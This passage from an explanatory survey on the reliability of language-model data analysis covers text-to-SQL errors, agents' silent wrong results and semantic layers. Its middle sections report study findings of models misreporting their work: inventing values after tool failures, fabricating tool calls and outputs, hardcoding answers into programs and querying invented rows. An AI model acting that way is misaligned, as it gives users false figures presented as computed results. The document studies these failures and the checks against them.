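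These percentages can't simply be averaged, because each study classifies errors differently. Mitra and colleagues group wrong joins with wrong conditions, and they count a wrong time condition as an error of operation, while the midnight error appears above under scope. The meaning of "semantic" also varies. *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) classes 30.9% of errors as semantic, compared with the 98.7% that Liu and colleagues found for CodeS. The term probably covers a narrower group there, since the study divides errors into seven categories. It also found that 26.0% of errors were problems of format. The systems in that study made more mistakes that software could catch without knowing the question.

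### An audit of 580 failed runs

Agents that work through many files and steps have more chances to make a silent error than a system that writes one query. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks against such errors and audits the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that writes code to analyze files and repeatedly checks its plan against the results. The agent used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks.

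DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the tasks. On 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. These silent errors occurred on 38% of all the tasks it attempted. It delivered no result on 84 tasks, so silent errors were almost five times as common as missing results.

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main cause and reported each cause as a share of the 970 tasks on which the agent delivered something. The last column of the table converts these figures into shares of the silent errors.

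| Main cause | Share of delivered results | Share of silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 42% |
| Wrong transformation of data | 12.4% | 30% |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, or invented or unsupported data | 11.8% | 28% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 100% |

These errors can look ordinary, as two examples from the paper show. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the lists without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one list with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In the other, an agent joined two tables by year, and one year disappeared from the result without warning.

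The 25-row table is easy to spot for someone who knows the answer should have five rows. A missing year is harder to notice, especially if the agent averages the remaining years and reports only the average.

The mix of causes partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. DS-STAR correctly answered 32.9% of the 450 questions in DABStep, a financial data benchmark, so about 300 of the 580 failures came from that benchmark. The audit covered only runs that scored zero. Some tasks allowed partial credit, and a partly correct result could also contain a silent error, so 405 is probably too low a count for this agent. A stronger model would presumably make fewer silent errors.

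### Right answers from wrong queries

A wrong query can also return the right number. Suppose the owner asks what the South region took in March, and the model again forgets about refunds:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'South'
  AND ordered_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-04-01';
```

The query returns 60 for the South, which is correct only because the South had no refunds that month. For the North, it returns 140 instead of 100.

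This kind of luck is more likely when a query covers few rows. If customers return 5% of orders, independently of one another, a region with n orders has no refunds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 orders and 0.6% for 100. Someone who tests a query on a small region could easily conclude that it works and then use it for the whole country.

Liu and colleagues count a query as wrong if it gives the right result only for the data currently in the database. However, they judged correctness mainly by comparing results on one database, so their benchmark could label queries like the one for the South as correct.

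### The Trace Integrity study

Dutta and Moharir tried to measure how often right answers come from faulty queries. They gave 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had it write SQL directly from the question and schema. Of the 100 queries, 84 ran and 20 returned the correct result. The other 64 ran but returned the wrong result, and these silent errors made up 80% of all the wrong answers.

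The researchers then used a program to compare each query with the reference query. A query failed if it didn't run or if it differed in an important way, such as a missing condition, a wrong join or a wrong grouping. From this they calculated the *Correct Answer / Invalid Trace rate*, or CAIT rate:

CAIT rate = correct answers whose query failed the checks ÷ all correct answers

Eleven of the 20 correct answers came from queries that failed, a rate of 55%. The rate was 59.1% when the model was prompted to summarize the steps in words before writing SQL, and 45.8% when it was prompted to fill in a structured plan.

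The 55% is based on only 20 correct answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 31.5% to 76.9%. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the intervals for the three prompts overlap too much to show which prompt is best. They also warn against treating 20% accuracy as a measure of what models can do on BIRD, because their setup was deliberately simple. A stronger model would have produced more correct answers to examine, and probably fewer that were correct by luck.

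A bigger problem is that a query can fail the checks without being wrong. The program checks for particular differences and can't always detect that two queries are equivalent. If the reference query uses a join and the model's query selects the same rows in another way, the program may report a missing join. The reference query may also be the faulty one, since Jin and colleagues found faults in about half of BIRD Mini-Dev's examples.

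The counts behind the 55% suggest that these problems are serious:

| | Passed the checks | Failed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 9 | 11 |
| Wrong result, query ran | 30 | 34 |
| Query didn't run | 0 | 16 |

Among the queries that ran, 55% of those with a correct result failed the checks, compared with 53% of those with a wrong result. Checks that could recognize faulty queries should fail a much larger share of those with wrong results, so these figures give little reason to believe that over half of the model's correct answers were lucky. Dutta and Moharir say that the failure rate includes queries the program couldn't verify, and that it doesn't measure how many queries were wrong.

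### Searching for data that exposes the error

A better way to test a query that returned the right answer is to search, as Zhu and Choi did, for a database on which it and the reference query return different results. For the South query, a single refunded order in the South is enough to make the results differ.

SpotIt, Klopfenstein and colleagues' program for this search, translates both queries into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying such formulas, then looks for a small database on which the two queries return different results. The search starts with tables of one row and goes up to five. When the solver finds such a database, SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

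The researchers applied SpotIt to ten systems on BIRD's development questions. One system, a version of CSC-SQL, had 1,094 answers marked correct. For 207 of them (19%), SpotIt found a database on which the model's query and the reference query returned different results.

A disagreement doesn't show which query is wrong, so the researchers inspected 50 of these cases by hand. The model's query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the rest. If the sample is representative, the model's query was wrong in about 54 of the 207 cases, or 5% of all the answers marked correct. Because the sample is small, the figure could be from about 3% to 8%. It could also be somewhat higher, because SpotIt couldn't analyze about 5% of the queries and would miss errors that only show up in larger tables.

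This estimate is much better evidence than the 55% from the Trace Integrity study because it starts from more than 1,000 correct answers instead of 20, and people decided which query was wrong. But it applies to only one system on one benchmark, and the rate may be higher for harder questions.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) used harder questions and had a language model invent new rows for each one, designed to expose likely mistakes. An answer counted as correct only if its query returned the same result as the reference query on both the original and the invented data. For five systems on BIRD, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points.

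On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, GPT 5.4's score fell from 40.0% to 29.6% when its queries were tested on data invented by one model, and to 25.9% on data invented by another. Of its 54 answers that had passed, 14 failed on the first set of invented data and 19 on the second. Errors in the reference queries may again explain some of these failures, but unlike Klopfenstein and colleagues, the researchers did not sort them by cause. Invented rows can also be unlike anything in a real database. Still, about a quarter to a third of the answers that passed depended on the particular rows in the test database, so a company that runs a model-written query every month has reason to test it on more than one month's data.

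## From the program's result to the number the user reads

A query returns its result to the software that ran it, not to the user. In most systems, that software adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model then writes the reply. The shop's database may therefore return 160 while the reply gives a different number. P(faithful report), the last factor in the product for an executed answer, is the probability that the reply states the result correctly.

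### Copying the result

Models usually copy numbers from a table correctly. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro tables from Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics, and compared the figures in its replies with the tables. The model got 3 of 210 figures wrong in one run and 2 of 190 in another, or a little over 1%. Newer models may do better, but the chance that a reply contains an error grows with the number of figures in it. Replies in the first run had about nine figures each. If each figure independently has a 1.4% chance of being wrong, about 12% of such replies contain at least one error.

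Long numbers are harder to copy. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied the sums that Python returned. Models also have to shorten numbers with many decimals, and some do this badly. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions using a program that simulates water chemistry. The right answer to one question was a pH of 2.751. The simulator's report gave that figure, but GPT-5.1 read only a second file, which it had asked the simulator to write and which gave 2.75065. It cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

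The researchers counted the cases where rounding led to the right option and cutting off digits led to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 1 of 35.

The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and find the step at which each answer went wrong. They compared two ways of delivering the simulator's report. The software either pasted it into the model's input or saved it as a file and gave the model a table of contents. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on questions with numeric answers:

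| Step | Report pasted in | Report saved as a file |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation produced the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| The agent saw the value, if the simulation produced it | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| The agent answered with the value, if it saw it | 95.3% | 82.4% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the chance that the agent saw a correct result and answered with it, which was 92% with the report pasted in and 75% with the report in a file. In a further test, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and let it continue from that same point under both conditions. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report pasted in and 61.8% with the report in a file.

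An instruction to answer from the simulator's report helped, but an instruction to round correctly did not. With the first instruction, GPT-5.2 used the right value in 98.8% of the cases where it saw that value. The report already showed each figure with as many digits as the answer options, so the model did not need to round. A database query can likewise round its result before returning it, for example to whole cents.

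For most of these questions, the last digit decided whether the answer was correct, though it rarely matters so much in practice. Few shop owners would mind reading that customers kept 66.66% of their orders instead of 66.67%. But in some failures, the agent's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, and the agent reported that quantity.

### Ignoring the program or not using one

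A model can also receive a correct result from a program and still answer with its own incorrect one. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the curve y = x²/2 − 9 and the origin. Python returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18, the value it had reached in its own reasoning.

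Cases like this made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. For a model that gets 40% of problems wrong, that would be at least 6% of all its answers. The 15% figure is approximate because a language model sorted the wrong answers. The prompt for one family of models told them they could choose whether to believe Python's output, which may have encouraged them to overrule it.

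Accepting every result would not be right either, because the program may be wrong. The researchers' remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote. At each token of the program, the software notes the probability that the model gave to its likeliest choice. For a program of n tokens, the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The software inserts a sentence telling the model to trust the result if the score is at least 0.96 and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The score has a weakness for database questions, because a model can write a familiar query with high confidence and still fail to account for refunds.

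A model may not run a program even when it has a tool for it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 runs, 30 by each of three models on each of ten tasks. One task was to count the customers in a file and calculate their average age. The models could run Python, but the instructions didn't tell them to. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, read the file and estimated the answers, and it failed all 30 times. DeepSeek V3.1 used Python and succeeded all 30 times. A user who knew only that both models had a code tool might wrongly assume that both answers came from a program.

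### Results that no tool returned

When a tool fails to return a usable result, the model may or may not report the failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with questions such as what the balance of a fictional bank account is. The software made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and always sent back something unusable. The main results cover 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer.

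The model gave a dishonest reply 14.1% of the time. All but one of these 97 replies presented a value that the tool's output could not support, and the other gave a false reason for not answering. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported an error:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
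| "OK", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", but out of date | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with unreadable characters as the value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

These rates overstate how often the model made up a number, because they include replies that repeated the unusable value. A customer who reads "Your balance is #Zx!!" will know that something is wrong. Treating missing data as zero is more dangerous, because a balance of zero looks like a real answer.

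Dishonest replies fell to 0.87% when a short addition to the prompt required the model to begin with a line, "OK" or "FAILED", stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. This probably worked because it gave the model an accepted alternative to answering. However, every tool call in the test failed, so the result doesn't show how often a model would wrongly write "FAILED" after a call that worked.

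Incomplete data can be more misleading than no data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents that used real files and databases. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. A reader who didn't know that rows were missing would have no reason to doubt the reported total.

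Agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of the runs with incomplete data of this kind. When the computer denied access to a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and gave no result in 78.1%, usually because they reported the problem. Sethi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with few dishonest replies when data was cut off. However, their tool cut off the value the question asked for, while half a table still contains enough data to produce a plausible total.

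Across all the faults, the rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 18.7% and 25.9% for two older Llama models. The researchers call all these answers fabricated, but they apply the label to any wrong answer that an agent asserted, even when the agent invented nothing, such as when it honestly added up half a table. Some of the other errors might have happened without a fault.

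Models can also report the output of a tool that doesn't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models 296 questions that need a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, but gave them no tools. A model might invent a function called `get_current_time` and the time it supposedly returned. Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of its replies. That rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before using tools, but only to 41.4% after similar training without the reasoning.

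These high rates come from a small 2024 model. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, invented tools in 4.1% of its replies with reasoning switched off and 5.4% with it on. The difference is about four replies out of 296 and could easily be chance. Reasoning can help when tools exist but fail. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents asserted wrong answers 8.3 percentage points more often when they worked without a chain of thought.

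A model may likewise write a program and then continue as if the program had run. Roig describes a case in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick asked for a script to be run, then wrote the tool's reply itself instead of waiting for it. The reply soon broke down into repeated fragments, but a tidier one could have passed for real output. A model's statement that it ran a query is therefore not evidence that it did. The software that runs the tools can record each call, and a user can check the model's claim against that record.

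### Programs that contain the answer

Even a record of a program that ran doesn't prove that the program calculated anything from the data. The shortest program that returns the shop's March takings is:

```python
print(160)
```

Python runs the code and returns 160, but the model stated that number in the code instead of having the code compute it from the orders, so the result would still be 160 if the owner deleted every order.

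Several versions of this problem appear in the runs Roig examined. Llama 4 Maverick could not get its program for counting customers to work, so it proposed "a hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5. It put those values into a few lines of Python and saved them as its final answer. In another task, Granite 4 Small had to total the orders from one region. It wrote a program that added 123.45 and 67.89, two numbers it had apparently made up. The program failed with a syntax error, but Granite still saved the correct sum of those numbers, 191.34, as its answer.

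Granite's most deceptive runs used a real database. When it failed to load some files, it created tables, filled them with a few invented rows, and queried those. The database software calculated correctly, and the query could have been correct too, so someone checking such an answer has to look at where the rows came from as well as at the query.

The problem is less obvious when the model copies real data into its program. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes pasted the whole customer file into its code instead of having Python open the file. All 30 of its answers were right, but any value it miscopied would have gone into the calculation, as in the tests with altered medal tables. Copying long data can also make a model repeat itself endlessly, as Llama and Granite sometimes did while pasting text or data into a program. A program that opens the file avoids both problems and works just as well on a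 longer file.

### The Data Commons experiment

The tables that Gemini copied from were part of a larger experiment at Google in 2024. The experiment's other design kept the model's own figures and put a second figure beside each one. Whenever the model wrote a statistic, it also wrote a question that a database could answer, such as "What share of the world's energy came from renewables in 2000?"

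Software then split the question into a measure, a place and details such as a date or a ranking. It matched these to a standard type of query, fetched the figure from Data Commons, and showed it with its source next to the model's figure. The model wrote its questions in ordinary language because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their codes would have been impractical.

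Radhakrishnan and colleagues collected about 400 replies containing statistics to teach two Gemma models this habit. A stronger model added the questions, and people rewrote those that did not follow the instructions. The researchers tested the trained models on 101 requests, nearly all of them about public statistics. Evaluators checked each figure for which Data Commons had returned a value, using official websites where necessary.

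| Result | Smaller model (366 statistics) | Larger model (114 statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked-up figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

When the two figures differ, a reader should prefer the looked-up one. With the smaller model, only the looked-up figure was right for 55.5% of the statistics, and only the model's figure was right for 2.7%. With the larger model, the shares were 49.1% and 7.0%. But a disagreement is little use as a warning if it appears beside almost every statistic, and it can't help a reader when both figures are wrong.

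Most of the wrong lookups came from the software that interpreted the questions. It often returned a related statistic, in many cases because Data Commons didn't have the one requested. In about 7% of cases, the model's question didn't properly describe the statistic in the sentence. The number from the database could then be accurate but answer a different question.

The models' own figures were so poor partly because the models were small and answered from memory. The training also seems to have made them write more statistics. A strong model of late 2026 would probably reproduce many more of the figures from memory, but it could not do so for figures published after its training.

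Many lookups returned no figure. The paper reports that 23% to 24% returned one, but its own counts give 46% for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28% for the larger one (114 of 407). The most common reason for failure was that Data Commons did not have the data, which happened in 30.0% of all lookups by the smaller model and 36.6% by the larger. When a lookup fails, the reader has no other figure to compare with the model's.

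In the design that supplied tables first, about 99% of the figures were accurate. This isn't comparable to the 58%, because it measures only whether Gemini faithfully copied figures from the tables it received, not whether those tables were the right ones for the question. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 replies used figures from the tables. Without Data Commons, Gemini gave statistics in just 9 replies, and 39% of those statistics were accurate.

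### Keeping the model from retyping the number

Software can prevent copying errors by inserting the number itself. The model writes a sentence with a *placeholder*, a name that stands for a value:

`You took {march_total} in March.`

The software has stored the query's result under the name `march_total`. It replaces the placeholder with 160, in whatever format the shop uses for money. The model can't drop or swap digits, because it doesn't write the number. If it uses a name that has no stored result, the software can stop and report an error, so an invented result doesn't reach the user unnoticed. An invented number could still get through if the model can write digits elsewhere in the reply. The software can forbid those digits, but it then has to make exceptions for things like dates.

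A placeholder ensures that the program's result is copied exactly, but the model can still describe it wrongly. If the model puts `{march_total}` in a sentence about April, the reader sees March's total labeled as April's. DeepSeek V3.1 made a related mistake in Roig's tests. When a company in the question was not in the database, it sometimes used the figures of a company with a similar name. A placeholder would not have prevented this, because it would have copied the wrong company's figures accurately.

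Conclusions can also be wrong when the figures they are drawn from are right. In one run of the Data Commons replies based on tables, 6.1% of the conclusions drawn from figures were incorrect and the data did not support another 22.0%. In the other run, 19.5% were incorrect and 4.1% were unsupported. One incorrect ranking left out a country that belonged in the top five. One unsupported conclusion, based on a median age of 35, was that a place had many young professionals and families. For simple comparisons, a program can choose the word as well as the number, so that "rose" appears only if the second figure is larger.

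Another option is to show the database's result table next to the model's text, so users can compare the two and spot a miscopied figure or a missing region. This works well for a table with two rows, but with 200 rows most people will probably read only the text.

Values can also pass from one program to another without going through the model. Suppose the owner wants a chart of daily takings. The model writes a query that saves the daily totals to a file and a second program that draws the chart from that file. The model doesn't have to read or write any of the totals, which also saves tokens. But a model that never reads the data can't detect problems in it, such as a month with totals for only 12 days. The programs can check for some of these problems, for example by counting the days before drawing the chart.

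If the model writes the numbers itself, software can compare them with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that picks out the main values in an answer and sends the answer back if none of those values appears in any tool's output. For sums, averages and counts, it also repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved. With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of wrong answers asserted as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of this gain may come from a stronger language model, which watched the agent's steps after an error and advised it.

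An earlier version asked a language model whether each answer was invented. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Comparing numbers in code is more dependable, but it can only show that an answer agrees with the data the agent received. The total of $32,000 would pass because it is the sum of the half of the table that the agent retrieved.

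## Restricting queries to agreed definitions

A model that writes SQL from a schema has to work out for every question what a word like "revenue" means and how the tables are related. With a *semantic layer*, people make those decisions once, by defining business measures, such as net revenue or number of orders, and linking each one to particular tables and columns. When a user asks a question, the model picks a measure and any filters, and ordinary software builds the SQL. Dave and colleagues describe this as changing the model's task from translating arbitrary language into SQL to matching a question to an agreed description of the data.

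### A definition for the shop's takings

The format differs between products, but the shop's bookkeeper might write something like this:

```yaml
measure: net_revenue
description: money kept from orders, without refunded orders
table: orders
calculation: SUM(amount)
condition: status = 'paid'
date: ordered_at
```

When the owner asks, "What did we take in March?", the model fills in a short request instead of writing a query:

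```yaml
measure: net_revenue
month: 2026-03
```

The software combines the two into the correct query for the March takings, and the database returns 160.

The three mistakes that turned this total into 200, 260 and 100 can't happen here, provided the software works correctly. The measure's definition excludes refunds, the request can't specify an unnecessary join, and the software writes every date range the same way.

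Questions that do need a join are harder. Suppose the owner asks for revenue by product. Order 1 contained a kettle and a teapot, and neither table records how its 100 is split between them. A model writing SQL could easily join the tables and report 100 for each. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent such double counting. Its definitions record which joins can multiply rows. The software totals each measure separately before joining, and produces no SQL if it has no supported way to do so.

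The model can still choose the wrong measure. If the bookkeeper has also defined `gross_sales`, which includes refunded orders, and the model uses it, the owner gets 200. The model can also query the wrong month or region. If a definition is wrong, every answer that uses it is wrong too, but correcting the definition once fixes them all.

### Eleven insurance questions

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, and two of its employees tested it against text-to-SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, took 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums from a public insurance benchmark and asked each one 20 times. They repeated a test that the company had run with GPT-4 in 2023.

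The new test had two configurations. The first used the original tables, which split the data so finely that three of the 11 questions needed longer chains of joins than the layer could build. For the second, a language model wrote three more tables, which joined some of the originals in advance, and matching definitions, so that the layer could handle all 11 questions.

| Method and model | Original tables: 8 questions the layer covers | Original tables: 3 it doesn't cover | Original tables: all 11 | With three extra tables: all 11 |
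|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | 26.9% | 48.3% | 32.7% | – |
| Text-to-SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Text-to-SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, GPT-4 (2023) | 83.1% | 0% | 60.5% | – |
| Semantic layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Semantic layer, GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% | 0% | 72.7% | 100% |

Text-to-SQL almost doubled its score on the original tables in a little over two years. The layer can answer only 8 of the 11 questions on those tables, so it can't score above 72.7% with any model. It returns an error message on the other three, which GPT-5.3 Codex answered correctly every time by writing SQL.

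The extra tables raised text-to-SQL's score by 25.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 19.6 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Switching to the layer on the same tables added less, another 8.2 and 15.9 points. A company that only improves its tables may therefore get much of the benefit.

Eleven questions is a very small sample. Asking each one 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but not how the methods would do on other questions. The language model also designed the extra tables to answer these particular questions, which a company can't do for questions nobody has asked yet.

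The layer can return wrong data without warning, because software can't detect that the model has picked the wrong measure. Ganz and Perigaud's claim that it "never silently returns wrong data" is therefore too strong. In a shorter run on the eight questions the layer's definitions covered, Claude Opus 4.6 still got about one answer in eight wrong through the layer.

### Questions without a definition

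Suppose the shop has no definition of profit, and the owner asks, "What profit did we make in March?" If the model requests a measure called `profit`, the software returns an error. But the model might instead treat `net_revenue` as close enough and report a profit of 160. *GROUND* (2026), which describes a system of enforced definitions, reports that the rules enforced by software held in every run with every model, but recognizing an undefined measure or deciding to ask the user still depended on the model's judgment.

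A semantic layer builds the same query from the same request, but a model may interpret the same question differently each time and send different requests, so the answers can still vary. InfoQ (2026) reported a mixed reaction to Anthropic's (2026) description of how its staff use Claude to analyze company data, with some specialists objecting that analytics should give the same result every time.

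Whether an error message is better than a number that may be wrong depends on how much harm a wrong number does. Count a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −k. If a layer covers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average value per question is

ca − kc(1 − a)

If text-to-SQL attempts every question and gets a share b right, its average value is

b − k(1 − b)

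Suppose the layer covers half the questions and gets 98% of them right, while text-to-SQL gets 85% of all questions right. The values are 0.49 − 0.01k and 0.85 − 0.15k, which are equal when k is about 2.6. The layer is the better choice if a wrong number does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of a figure in a tax return, but not of a quick look at which product is selling best. The calculation assumes that every question outside the definitions produces an error message. The case for the layer is weaker if some of them produce wrong numbers instead, like the false profit figure.

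A company can also use both methods. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the layer wherever it covers a question and text-to-SQL for other exploratory questions. On the original insurance tables, their figures imply that this combination would answer 91.8% of questions correctly with Sonnet 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex, if the system always recognized which questions the layer covered.

The drawback is that readers can't tell whether an answer came from an agreed definition or a newly written query. Anthropic's system labels each answer to show whether the figure came from the semantic layer, a curated reference or a raw table. Anthropic acknowledges that the label doesn't make the answer more correct.

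### Definitions without the software

Some of the benefit may come simply from writing the definitions down. Cube, another company that sells a semantic layer, tested this by giving models a document instead of software that builds queries. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) asked three models 100 questions about a retailer's data and could grade 99 of them. The models had one attempt to write each SQL query with only the schema, and one with an added document of about 9,000 characters on the retailer's measures and conventions.

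| Model | Schema only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document supplied facts that the models could not get from the schema. For example, one table recorded each product's daily stock. Models often added up the daily figures and got totals about 1,000 times too large, until the document included an instruction to use the latest day. Another table used promotion number 1 to mean "no discount". The data ended in 2009, so models that counted back from today's date to find "last quarter" got empty results.

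Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depended on such conventions, so the gain may be smaller on a more ordinary set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers, although any preference for Claude's answers should affect both conditions about equally. Even with the document, roughly 30% of the answers were wrong, many of them on questions about things the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations.

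The researchers argue that the gain is a lower bound on what software-built queries could achieve, because a model can ignore a document but not software, though they acknowledge that they didn't test this. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it and found the opposite. Two of its four authors work at Chungbuk National University in South Korea and the other two at DAQUV, a company.

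Researchers gave an agent 332 difficult tasks from Spider 2.0-Lite and a semantic layer for each database. In one version, the agent could send requests to software that translated them into SQL. In the other, it could only look up the table and column expression behind each definition in the layer. The agent wrote the final query in both versions. The lookup version scored higher in all eight combinations of model and database they tested, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's BigQuery, it scored 18.3 points higher.

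The translator's limits probably explain part of this result. It could join tables only one step apart, and it failed to produce working SQL for 10% of the measures defined for one group of databases and 15% of those for the other. Spider 2.0 also requires long, unusual queries that few companies would define in advance. The experiment shows that a restrictive translator can limit a capable model, but not how well a layer would handle the routine questions it was built for.

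The definitions themselves were clearly useful. When the researchers replaced the table and column names with meaningless codes and gave Gemini neither the translator nor the lookup, its score fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. Gemini wasn't allowed to inspect the schema, so it had previously been guessing the real names from the names of the measures.

Ai's system is more restrictive than the one Khoeurn and colleagues tested, because it does not let the model write any SQL. In the insurance database used in dbt Labs' test, a single table links people to policies as holders, selling agents or underwriters. A query that leaves out the role can credit a sale to the customer who bought the policy. In Ai's system, the model chooses between relationships such as "holds" and "sold", and the software adds the matching condition to the query.

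Ai asked 38 questions three times each. The restricted system answered 37 of them correctly every time, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL from the schema. Over the 114 attempts, the restricted system declined to answer once and never returned a wrong number, while the other model returned 29 wrong results. However, Ai developed the software while inspecting the benchmark and gave the definitions only to the restricted system. Ganz and Perigaud also gave the measure definitions only to the layer, so neither study can show how much of the gain came from the definitions rather than the software.

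### Where the definitions come from

Companies often don't write down their rules for calculating metrics. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate how much a conference had added to the sales pipeline, the total value of deals a company hopes to close. Given only the table definitions, the agent returned 4.4 times the right amount. The marketing team knew to count each customer once, to include only deals that began after the conference, and to ignore people who registered but didn't attend, but the tables recorded none of these rules.

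Sikaria's team tested several ways of giving an agent such rules, using 107 real questions from the company's own staff:

| What the agent received | All 107 questions | 61 questions that need a join |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology | at most 44% | at most 18% |
| Measures mined from analysts' past queries | 83% | 82% |

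An ontology is a formal map of a company's concepts and how they relate. For the mined measures, software extracted definitions from a log of analysts' past queries and checked them against the data. The queries contained these rules because the analysts had needed them to get the right answers. The agent scored 84% when the definitions were in SQL and 75% when the same logic was in English.

The agent wrote its own SQL throughout, so this is another test of what a model should read, not of whether software should build the queries. Some of the gain may also come from past queries that had already answered the same questions, since many of the 107 questions came from dashboards and requests to analysts. If so, the gain would be smaller on new questions.

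Commercial interests are also involved. Sikaria published the results in Context & Chaos, a newsletter formerly called Metadata Weekly. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists a co-founder of Atlan as the newsletter's writer, and Atlan's *AI Agents for Data Analytics* promotes a product that supplies agents with such context. Sikaria also describes the test data as "as messy as any customer's", which suggests that the team works for a vendor.

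Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports nearly the opposite result with past queries. When it had a model generate definitions from raw tables and query logs, the results were worse than with a smaller set curated by people. Letting the agent search thousands of past queries changed accuracy by less than one point, even though those queries contained the needed information for about 80% of the questions it got wrong. Sikaria's team checked its mined definitions against the data, which may explain part of the difference. The quality of the hand-written definitions used for comparison may explain more, because mined definitions can more easily outperform a poor set.

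Estimates of the work involved also vary widely. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* says its document takes an analyst an afternoon to write, but warns that the approach fails if a team hasn't agreed on what revenue means. The hand-built setups in Sikaria's test took about 160 hours and scored near the bottom.

Definitions also go out of date. Suppose the shop starts giving partial refunds and records those orders as "part-refunded". The measure `net_revenue` counts only orders with the status "paid", so it leaves out the money the shop kept from these orders. Queries still run, but any total that should include such an order is too low. A semantic layer can therefore introduce silent errors that affect everyone who uses the measure.

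Anthropic's agent relies on a semantic layer and on reference documents about the company's data. Its accuracy on test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month when nobody maintained the documents. The company now stores them alongside the code that defines its tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the documents. About 90% of changes to its data models now include such an update.

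Each new definition lets people answer more questions through a layer, but it also adds to this work, and someone has to approve it. So it makes sense to start with measures that many people ask for or that feed important decisions. The shop would need `net_revenue` long before a definition for a question the owner asks once a year.

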